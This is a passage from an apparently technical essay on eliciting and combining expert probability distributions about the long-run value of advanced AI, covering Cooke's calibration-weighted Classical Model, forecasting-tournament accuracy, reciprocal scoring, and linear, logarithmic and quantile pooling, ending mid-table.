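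Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, disputes both ingredients. If the value of consumption had no limit near zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were far below one in a trillion. People don't behave this way, and few would say they should. Nordhaus also argues that a firm upper bound on warming is enough to remove the infinity, and that records from Antarctic ice suggest a bound of about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. He adds that averaging the upper limits of 22 studies overstates the tail unless all the studies used the same data.

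He then estimates how heavy the tail of economic disasters has been. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, ten-year declines in output follow a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for the very worst cases. In a simplified version of the model, expected marginal utility is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 1 plus the exponent. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is more than economists usually observe.

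This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every country in the data had neighbours that could trade with it or send aid, and none of the countries died out. We can't learn much from national recessions and civil wars about disasters that affect everyone at once. The argument about upper bounds is stronger, but Weitzman had anticipated it. Even if physics limits the temperature, the damage at high temperatures is so uncertain that it has no usable limit. AI doesn't even have an equivalent of the temperature record. Nordhaus himself lists "robotic enslavement" among the other events whose tails deserve attention.

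Nordhaus also points out that an infinite expected loss doesn't by itself imply that any particular policy is worthwhile. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should make no difference to what we spend on stopping smaller ones. This matters for elicitation because the analyst should compare what happens with and without a given policy, and parts of the tail that the policy doesn't affect drop out of the comparison. If the policy changes the chance of the very worst outcomes, though, the analyst still has to account for them.

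He also suggests a practical test. Suppose a building code is based only on earthquakes likely to occur at least once a century, and bans construction within 100 metres of a fault. An analyst can repeat the calculation with thousand-year earthquakes included, then ten-thousand-year ones, and see whether the recommended distance levels off. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the tail is so dominant that no best policy exists. If it levels off slowly, the tail matters but there is still a best policy.

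The same test works for the expert with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 100. The table shows how much of the mean comes from values below each cutoff.

| Cutoff | Lognormal | Pareto tail, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 16 | 14 |
| 99.9th percentile | 31 | 26 |
| 99.99th percentile | 41 | 37 |
| 99.999th percentile | 47 | 49 |
| 99.9999th percentile | 49 | 60 |
| None | 50 | Infinite |

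Both columns keep rising through the 99.99th percentile, and the lognormal is the higher of the two. The lognormal column levels off only after that, and the other never does. To tell the two distributions apart, the analyst would need the expert's opinion about outcomes with a probability of one in 100,000 or less.

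## Weighting experts by their calibration

When experts give very different percentiles for the same quantity, an analyst can weight them equally or give more weight to those with better records. The best-known method for weighting experts by their records is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. It tests each expert on calibration questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon know. Officials relied on it during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and analysts have also applied it to melting ice sheets and food-borne disease.

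The value of advanced AI can be negative, which interferes with one of the model's two scores. It also isn't clear which calibration questions would show whether an expert has any skill at judging that value.

### How the Classical Model scores an expert

Each expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each of about ten calibration questions. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the true answers should fall into the bands in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% in the long run.

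The statistical accuracy score measures how well the actual proportions match. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, starts from the quantity

r = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in band i, and pᵢ is the share that should be there. An empty band adds nothing. The score is the p-value of r, which is the probability that an accurate expert would get an r at least this large by bad luck. With four bands, the analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

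Suppose that 2 of an expert's 10 answers fall below the 5th percentile, 3 fall in each of the two middle bands, and 2 fall above the 95th percentile. Then r = 20 × (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 0.667) = 6.2, and the score is 0.10. The table compares this result with others.

| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
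| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |

Going from four misses to six divides the score by more than 50. The expert in the last row gave ranges that contained every answer, but always put the median too low. Nobody can score above 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer band, which is impossible. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, and regards the number as a compromise, given the experts' limited patience.

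Cooke grades the whole set of answers together because adding up separate scores can hide poor calibration. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total from a proper scoring rule whether heads comes up 50 times or 100 times.

Very wide ranges can also earn a good accuracy score, as the second row shows, so the model also scores information. The analyst sets a background scale that runs from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' answers and the true answer, if known, and usually adds 10% at each end. The information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ), where bᵢ is the share of the background scale that band i takes up. Narrower ranges generally score higher. On a background scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

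An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and information scores. If the expert with the narrower ranges has an accuracy score of 0.10 and the other has 0.83, the products are 0.12 and 0.46, so the second expert gets about 80% of the weight despite having ranges twice as wide. Accuracy usually affects the weights more than information does, because information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

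Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the combined forecast is a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions. The cutoff ensures that, in the long run, experts maximize their expected weight by stating their true beliefs. The analyst may set it at 0.05 or 0.01, or choose the value that gives the combined forecast the best score. This second method often leaves only one or two experts.

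### Evidence that the weights help

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 on accuracy. To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, such as being tired or getting awkward questions, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that about four-fifths of the panels had lasting differences between experts.

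Weighting experts by their calibration may not improve forecasts. In 2008, Robert Clemen objected that analysts were testing the weights on the same questions they had used to calculate them, which favours any weighting scheme. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the combined forecast on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers later repeated this test on larger sets of studies, and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

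In reply, Colson and Cooke (2017) argue in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Likewise, removing a head cuts the forecast for heads to 32%. Over all ten tosses, the performance-weighted forecast looks nearly 90 times worse than the equally weighted one. The bias is real, but this example makes it look as large as possible, because equal weights are exactly right for a fair coin.

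Later tests removed several questions at a time. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every way of dividing the questions into one set for calculating the weights and another for testing them. Colson and Cooke prefer to use 80% of the questions for calculating the weights, because smaller sets make the weights unstable.

| Test | Studies | Performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question at a time | 14 | 9 |
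| Eggstaff and co-authors, every division | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% for the weights | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% for the weights | 49 | 42 |

The rows overlap because the 49 studies include the 33. If the two schemes were equally good, a result like 42 out of 49 would have a probability of about one in five million.

"Better" here means a higher product of accuracy and information, and the gain comes entirely from information. In the 33 studies, performance weighting scored about three-quarters as high as equal weighting on accuracy for new questions, but about twice as high on information. Its ranges were roughly half as wide and only slightly less reliable. That is a good tradeoff for most purposes, but possibly not for someone who mainly fears overconfidence about a catastrophe.

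Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. The typical error of the simple average of the experts' medians was 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted one. The second ratio means that the performance-weighted median reduced the error by about 39%, not by 65% as they report. The equally weighted median reduced it by 32%, so most of the improvement comes from combining whole distributions. Weighting by performance removes only about 12% of the remaining error. In one example, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200 and the average of their medians was 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

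The advantage also varies a lot between studies, and is greatest when the panel includes a very accurate expert. In a study labelled "San Diego", equal weights did better however the analysts divided the questions. In one labelled "Spain", the accuracy score was below 0.0001 with either scheme, because no weighting can make a panel accurate when everyone on it is badly wrong. Individual weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the weights of seven of the 20 experts varied between zero and 100% depending on which 13 of the 16 questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method in general, but not any particular set of weights.

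In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with five measures of accuracy. Four favoured performance weights. The exception was a version of the CRPS, which they think overlooks important biases. Cooke illustrates the problem with the ordinary CRPS. If the true answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an expert who always predicts an even spread from 0 to 0.7 rules out 30% of them, and one who always predicts an even spread from 0.3 to 0.7 rules out 60%, yet both have the same expected score. The new test shows that the result is robust to the choice of measure, but it adds no new forecasts because it used the same 49 studies, and Cooke was one of its authors.

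### Information scores for values that can be negative

Cooke advises using a logarithmic background scale when experts reason in orders of magnitude, as they would about the value of advanced AI. But a logarithmic scale can't include both negative and positive values, so the analyst has to use a linear one, on which the most extreme expert sets the range for everybody.

Suppose three experts give a 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile for the value of AI in some unit. Expert A answers −10, 1 and 20. Expert B answers −100, 10 and 200, a range ten times as wide. Expert C answers −1 million, 10 and 1 million. The table shows their information scores on a linear scale, with and without C on the panel, and on the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, which can include negative values and zero.

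| Background scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, without C | 1.96 | 0.05 | |
| Linear, with C | 9.87 | 7.80 | 0.02 |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine (c = 1), with C | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Without C, A's score is 38 times B's. Adding C makes A and B both look extremely well informed and reduces that ratio to 1.3, although neither has changed an answer. If all three are equally accurate, C gets about 0.1% of the weight, but C's answers still dominate the mean. The top 5% of C's distribution adds at least 0.001 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50 to the mean, and the bottom 5% subtracts at least as much.

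This matters most with the more common version of the weights, which calculates information separately for each question, including those without a known answer. The other version averages information over the calibration questions, so the problem arises only if some of those questions have signed answers.

Using the inverse hyperbolic sine scale instead of the linear scale reduces the ratio of A's score to C's from more than 500 to about 30. That is still far more than the usual factor of three, and the ratio depends on the choice of c.

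Asking for the sign first and then the size avoids the problem, because the analyst can use one ordinary logarithmic scale for gains and another for losses. However, each question then tests only half of the expert's answer. A positive true value gives no evidence about the expert's percentiles for losses. The analyst would need many questions to test both halves, including enough with negative true values.

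### Calibration questions for the value of AI

The Classical Model assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the question of interest. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) therefore recommends questions from the same field whose answers will be known soon after the interview. For a forecast of childhood vaccination in 2030, for example, an analyst could ask about vaccination figures due out next month. Questions about the past, or about a neighbouring field, are less desirable, and questions about the past of a neighbouring field are a last resort.

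They also want calibration questions to have the same format as the question of interest, because they see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. In two studies, experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

No calibration question has the same form as "How valuable will advanced AI be in the long run?", but an analyst could test some of the ingredients:

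- AI capabilities a year from now, such as scores on difficult benchmarks.
- Harms and benefits in data that will soon come out, such as next year's reported losses from cybercrime.
- The results of unpublished trials of AI tools in schools or hospitals, which could be positive or negative.
- The effects of earlier technologies, if the experts don't already know the figures.

The trials are probably the best of these for testing judgments about sign, and the analyst could ask about them in the same format, sign first and then size. But none of the four can show whether an expert can predict how today's AI systems will affect civilization in a century, and questions with known answers can't test the expert's judgment of what is worth having.

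The answers to AI questions also tend to share a cause. If progress is faster than expected, an expert may underestimate ten benchmark scores at once, and the accuracy score treats these as ten independent mistakes. Suppose an expert's ranges are perfectly calibrated, but all ten answers rise and fall together with the pace of progress. There is then a 5% chance that all ten lie above the expert's 95th percentiles, which gives a score of less than one in a trillion. The analyst should therefore choose questions whose answers depend on different causes, even if some of the questions seem less relevant.

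### How accurate forecasts about AI have been

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the closest thing to a real test. Its 169 participants answered short-run questions and questions about threats to humanity by 2100. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

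Both groups greatly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
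| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, so this calculation exaggerates the difference, but the experts clearly did better on these questions.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture. A panel's weights would therefore depend heavily on how many questions the analyst took from each field.

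Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. People score well on such questions by expecting little to change, which may be the wrong habit for judging advanced AI. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is much more than the gap between the groups.

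Another group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI, made forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
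| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were mostly close on benchmarks and much further off on AI's effects in the wider world. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. An estimate of AI's value depends more on its social effects than on benchmark scores, so skill at predicting benchmarks may be a poor guide to skill at predicting those effects.

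### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The tournament's organizers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would therefore have barely changed the panel's estimate of existential risk.

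Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions, and skilled forecasters may disagree on this subject for other reasons. Only long-run outcomes could show whether it helps. Either way, their track records can't settle the disagreement.

Similarly, in the survey of 2025 forecasts, participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. Someone may expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think that benchmarks reveal little about when machines will be able to do everything else.

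Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some members of the public in the LEAP panel. Those with better scores tended to expect slower AI progress on several questions, including drug discovery and self-driving taxis, but faster growth in AI investment. The correlations were weak, never stronger than 0.27.

Some calibration skill is likely to carry over, since people who know how wide to make a range about rainfall probably also know to widen it for the far future. But the score only measures how often the truth falls beyond the outer percentiles, and outcomes provide very little evidence about the shape of the tail beyond them. For the value of AI, calibration questions are probably most useful for identifying experts whose ranges are far too narrow, because the evidence doesn't support a finer ranking.

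The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when the institute will be able to compare accuracy over eight years with views about the longer term. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### What one mathematical question can show

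The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved by 2025. In August and September of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 LEAP experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve it. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts answered above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

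On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but noted some controversy. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the most classical and compelling of the problems.

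So an event that the median expert thought 20% likely within five years happened within one. But the LEAP question will almost certainly resolve as "no" for 2027, because it requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognize the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication and for mathematicians to generally accept the solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says he read these rules and gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. He points out that the first prize came seven years after publication. A similar delay would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well.

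Under squared error, Mayland's 2% for 2027 will score 0.0004, while an answer of 10% will score 0.01, where lower is better. The difference will reflect how carefully people read the rules and will have little to do with whether they foresaw what AI could do.

Even if the question had been about the proofs themselves, a single result would have been weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster had given the proofs a 20% chance of appearing by 2030 and another had given them 80%. Their appearance would favour the second forecaster by four to one. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now be 80% confident in the second, but events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The earlier underestimates of AI progress strengthen the case, though all these errors may share one cause.

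The members of the public with better records were among those who expected slower progress on this question, so weighting the public's forecasts by past accuracy would have moved their combined forecast slightly in the wrong direction.

It is also evidence only about the speed of AI progress. The LEAP panel expects rapid progress to bring both a higher risk of catastrophe and longer lives. An expert who foresaw the proofs therefore deserves more credit for predicting the pace of AI, but not for judging whether its effects will be good.

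### Scoring forecasters against one another

An analyst can't wait until 2100 to score forecasts about that year. One alternative is reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021. It grades forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. For example, an organizer might divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If you expect the other group to be careful and well informed, your best prediction of their answer is your own best estimate of the truth, so you have an incentive to estimate the truth carefully.

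Murphy and colleagues list reciprocal scoring among the methods LEAP may use for questions without a checkable answer, but the panel did not use it in its first three waves. They report that combined expert forecasts made in a similar way in the 2021 study turned out to be accurate.

The incentive fails for someone who expects the others to be wrong. A forecaster who thinks an event is 20% likely, but expects the other group to say 3%, earns the best score by answering 3%. The analyst then loses the dissenting opinion, which may be the most valuable one on the panel.

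The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table shows how two forecasts would have scored under squared error, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Penalty against the superforecasters' answer | Penalty against what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
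| 60% | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Reciprocal scoring would have given a perfect grade to the forecast that was nearly six times worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who were better at predicting others' answers also tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. This could mean that people with better judgment are less worried, or that people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what is typical. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

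Reciprocal scoring is better suited to the probabilities of concrete outcomes than to forecasts of value. An expert who thinks the loss of future generations matters enormously may know that most of the panel disagrees. To score well, that expert has to report a distribution based on the panel's values instead of their own, even if everyone agrees about what AI will do.

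## Combining distributions that disagree about the sign

An analyst can weight the experts equally or by their calibration, but either way has to choose a rule for combining their distributions into one. The three most common rules give similar results when the experts roughly agree, but they can support opposite decisions when one expert expects a great gain and another a great loss.

### Three rules and one disagreement

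In each formula below, wᵢ is the weight of expert i, and the weights sum to one.

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is expert i's probability that the value is no greater than x, the combined probability is

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x).

Quantile averaging averages the experts' values at each percentile. If Qᵢ(u) is the value at expert i's percentile u, the combined value is

Q(u) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(u).

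The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probabilities together, after raising each one to the power of that expert's weight:

p(x) = (1/Z) × Π pᵢ(x)^wᵢ,

where Π stands for a product and Z is whatever number makes the results sum to one. For a continuous quantity, pᵢ(x) is a density.

Suppose expert A gives a 90% chance that the value of AI is +100 and a 10% chance that it is −100, while expert B gives the reverse. With equal weights, the rules produce these forecasts:

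| Rule | −100 | 0 | +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Quantile averaging | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The linear pool averages 90% and 10% to get 50%. The logarithmic pool gives each outcome √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling. In quantile averaging, both experts have a value of −100 below the 10th percentile and +100 above the 90th. Between those percentiles, A's value is +100 and B's is −100, so the combined forecast puts 80% on zero, an outcome that neither expert thinks possible.

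All three forecasts have a mean of zero, but they can lead to different choices. A safeguard that costs 10 and halves any loss is worth buying under either pool, where it would save 25 on average, but not under the quantile average, where it would save only 5. The quantile average gives a loss the same 10% probability that A does, even though B has equal weight and thinks a loss is 90% likely.

The logarithmic pool avoids zero here only because both experts rule it out completely. Suppose instead that A's forecast is a bell curve centered on +100 with a standard deviation of 20, and B's is the same curve centered on −100. Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool then both produce a bell curve centered on zero. Each expert gives values between −50 and 50 a 0.6% chance, but their chance in the combined forecast is 98.8%. The linear pool keeps both peaks. The logarithmic pool also keeps them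 if each expert's curve has both peaks, with 90% of the probability in one and 10% in the other.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If A's curve were centered near plus a million and B's near minus a million, the quantile average would still have a standard deviation of 20. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so its standard deviation would grow from 102 to about a million.

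An analyst who asked for the sign first and then the size can combine the answers in the same order. All the answers within a branch have the same sign, so quantile averaging can't cancel a gain against a loss. Suppose expert A gives a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 10, while expert B gives a 10% chance of gaining 10 and a 90% chance of losing 1,000. Their means are 89 and −899, which average −405. If the analyst averages the chances of a gain (50%), the gains (55) and the losses (505) with equal weights, the mean comes out as −225, because B's loss counts for too little even though B thinks a loss is much more likely than A does. To recover −405, the analyst has to weight each expert's gain by the probability that expert gave to a gain, and each expert's loss by the probability that expert gave to a loss.

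### Heavy tails and zeros

The mean of a linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' means. If 99 experts each have a mean of +50 and one has a mean of −1,000,000, an equally weighted pool has a mean of about −9,950. If the last expert's expected loss is infinite, so is the pool's, even if that expert's weight is one in a billion. Quantile averaging doesn't help, because it always gives the same mean as the linear pool.

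The heaviest tail dominates a linear pool, but in a logarithmic pool one expert with a thin enough tail can overrule everyone else. If all the experts' losses follow power laws, the pooled exponent is the weighted average of their exponents. For example, exponents of 0.5 and 2 give 1.25 with equal weights, so the pooled mean is finite even though the first expert's is infinite. The first expert would need at least two-thirds of the weight to make it infinite. If just one expert has a lognormal tail, the pooled mean is finite whatever the others believe and however little weight that expert has.

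In a logarithmic pool, one expert can also rule out an outcome by giving it zero probability, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. A tiny probability has a milder effect. If nine experts give extinction a 10% chance and a tenth gives it one in a billion, the linear pool gives 9% and the logarithmic pool gives 1.7%. In the AI Impacts survey, 36% of respondents gave zero probability to at least one of the two extremes, "extremely good" and "extremely bad", so a logarithmic pool of all the answers would rule out at least one of those extremes.

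This veto makes sense when an expert has seen something the others haven't. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it a 0.04% chance and the other two 49.98% each. A second person does the same with the second bed. The linear pool gives the third bed only about 50%, but the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is much closer to the estimate of someone who had looked under both beds.

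Experts on the long-run value of AI have mostly seen the same evidence, and nobody has been able to check the outcome directly, so a probability near zero may reflect overconfidence more than private knowledge. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. A logarithmic pool gives 3.2%, but the post recommends the plain average, 5.5%. The average is right if one of the experts is correct and each is equally likely to be.

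The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after the analyst combines their forecasts. Suppose A and B both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the outcome will be good. A's probability of a good outcome rises from 90% to 98.8%, and B's rises from 10% to 50%. The logarithmic pool gives 90% in either order. The linear pool gives 90% if the analyst combines the forecasts first, but 74% if the experts update first. To get 90% in the second case, the analyst would have to raise A's weight from 50% to 82%, because A thought this evidence more likely to appear than B did.

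### Tests on ordinary quantities

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler's *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) compared quantile averaging with the linear pool on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better, both when the linear pool's forecasts were too narrow and when they were too wide.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that the linear pool is underconfident when each forecaster's stated uncertainty is realistic, and that the underconfidence grows as the forecasters disagree more. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion, but notes that the traditional linear pool can be useful when the experts are overconfident. The pool's extra width then makes up for the experts' narrow ranges.

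Most experts in formal elicitations do seem to be overconfident. Cooke tested the rules on the 49 studies that he and his colleagues used to evaluate performance weights. The table shows each rule's average information score and how many times its accuracy score fell below each of two thresholds.

| Rule | Accuracy below 0.05 | Accuracy below 0.001 | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 studies | 1 study | 0.49 |
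| Linear pool, performance weights | 3 studies | 1 study | 1.01 |
| Quantile averaging | 28 studies | 15 studies | 1.03 |

Quantile averaging produced ranges about as informative as those from performance weighting, but they were often in the wrong place. (Performance weighting had an advantage, because Cooke tested it on the same questions that set the weights.) *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) calls quantile averaging a "rather severe mistake" and gives a simple example. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and overlaps with neither.

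The two sets of results probably differ because they come from different kinds of forecasters. Professional economists forecast the same few quantities repeatedly from similar data, so much of their disagreement may be noise that averaging cancels out. Most of the experts in Cooke's data were poorly calibrated, and their ranges often didn't overlap.

Neither dataset is a good test of methods for combining distributions over the value of AI. Growth and inflation can be negative, but economists' forecasts usually differ by only a few percentage points and rarely split between a boom and a collapse. Most of Cooke's 49 studies cover subjects like volcanoes, infections and the effectiveness of grants. A few involve effects that could have either sign, such as the change in food prices after Brexit, but Cooke's comparison doesn't separate them from the rest.

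Some of the quantities in the 49 studies seem to span many orders of magnitude. The average error of the experts' averaged medians was 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for the median of the equally weighted linear pool. However, the errors behind the first figure have a standard deviation of about 33,300, which suggests that a single question produced nearly all of that average. Averaging can produce very large errors when a quantity has a huge range, but this result doesn't show how often that happens.

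Two of the studies, one on IQ and earnings in India and the other on oil, show how hard it is to know in advance whether quantile averaging will work. In both, the experts' ranges didn't overlap, and the experts were about equally informative. But quantile averaging had an accuracy score of 0.45 in the first and about two in ten billion in the second. The scores differed because of where the true answers fell relative to the experts' ranges, which Cooke points out nobody could have known beforehand.

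In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) suggest a way to choose between quantile averaging and the linear pool when nobody can check the results. They work on epidemic forecasts, where many projections depend on policies that governments may never adopt. In their view, quantile averaging assumes that each forecast is a noisy version of one underlying distribution, so it treats the differences between forecasts as errors to cancel out, whereas the linear pool assumes that each forecast describes a real possibility, so it treats the differences as part of the uncertainty.

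The choice then depends on whether the truth is likely to lie between the experts' estimates. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites a study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both pools when the individual forecasts had large biases, perhaps because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Cooke also recommends quantile averaging for interpolation, such as using estimates of how far a pollutant spreads sideways at 10 and 20 kilometres downwind to estimate its spread at 15 kilometres.

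If A is right that AI will probably be enormously valuable, or B is right that it will probably be disastrous, a value near zero is unlikely. The linear pool is therefore safer for combining judgments about the sign. Quantile averaging is more defensible for combining estimates of the size of a gain or loss from people who agree on how it would come about.

### Means, medians and the headlines of AI surveys

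Many surveys use the median, which limits the influence of extreme answers. For the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, Grace and colleagues found that the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median was 5% in both years. The mean fell partly because the share of respondents who gave at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. A journalist could accurately report either that researchers had become much less worried or that the typical researcher's view hadn't changed.

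An expected loss calculated from a linear pool uses the mean probability. If an extremely bad outcome counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 90 using the 2023 mean and 50 using the median.

An analyst can also combine whole distributions by taking the median probability at each value. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that this is better calibrated than taking the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But the median is unstable when experts split into two camps of nearly equal size. Suppose 51 experts put the probability of a good outcome at 90% and 49 put it at 10%. The median is 90%. If two experts switch from the first camp to the second, the median drops to 10%, while the mean moves only from 50.8% to 49.2%.

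AI Impacts' data on when AI will be able to do all human work contain a similar split. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves (a linear pool). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and found that the headline result depends heavily on choices that most readers never see.

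| Question | Rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
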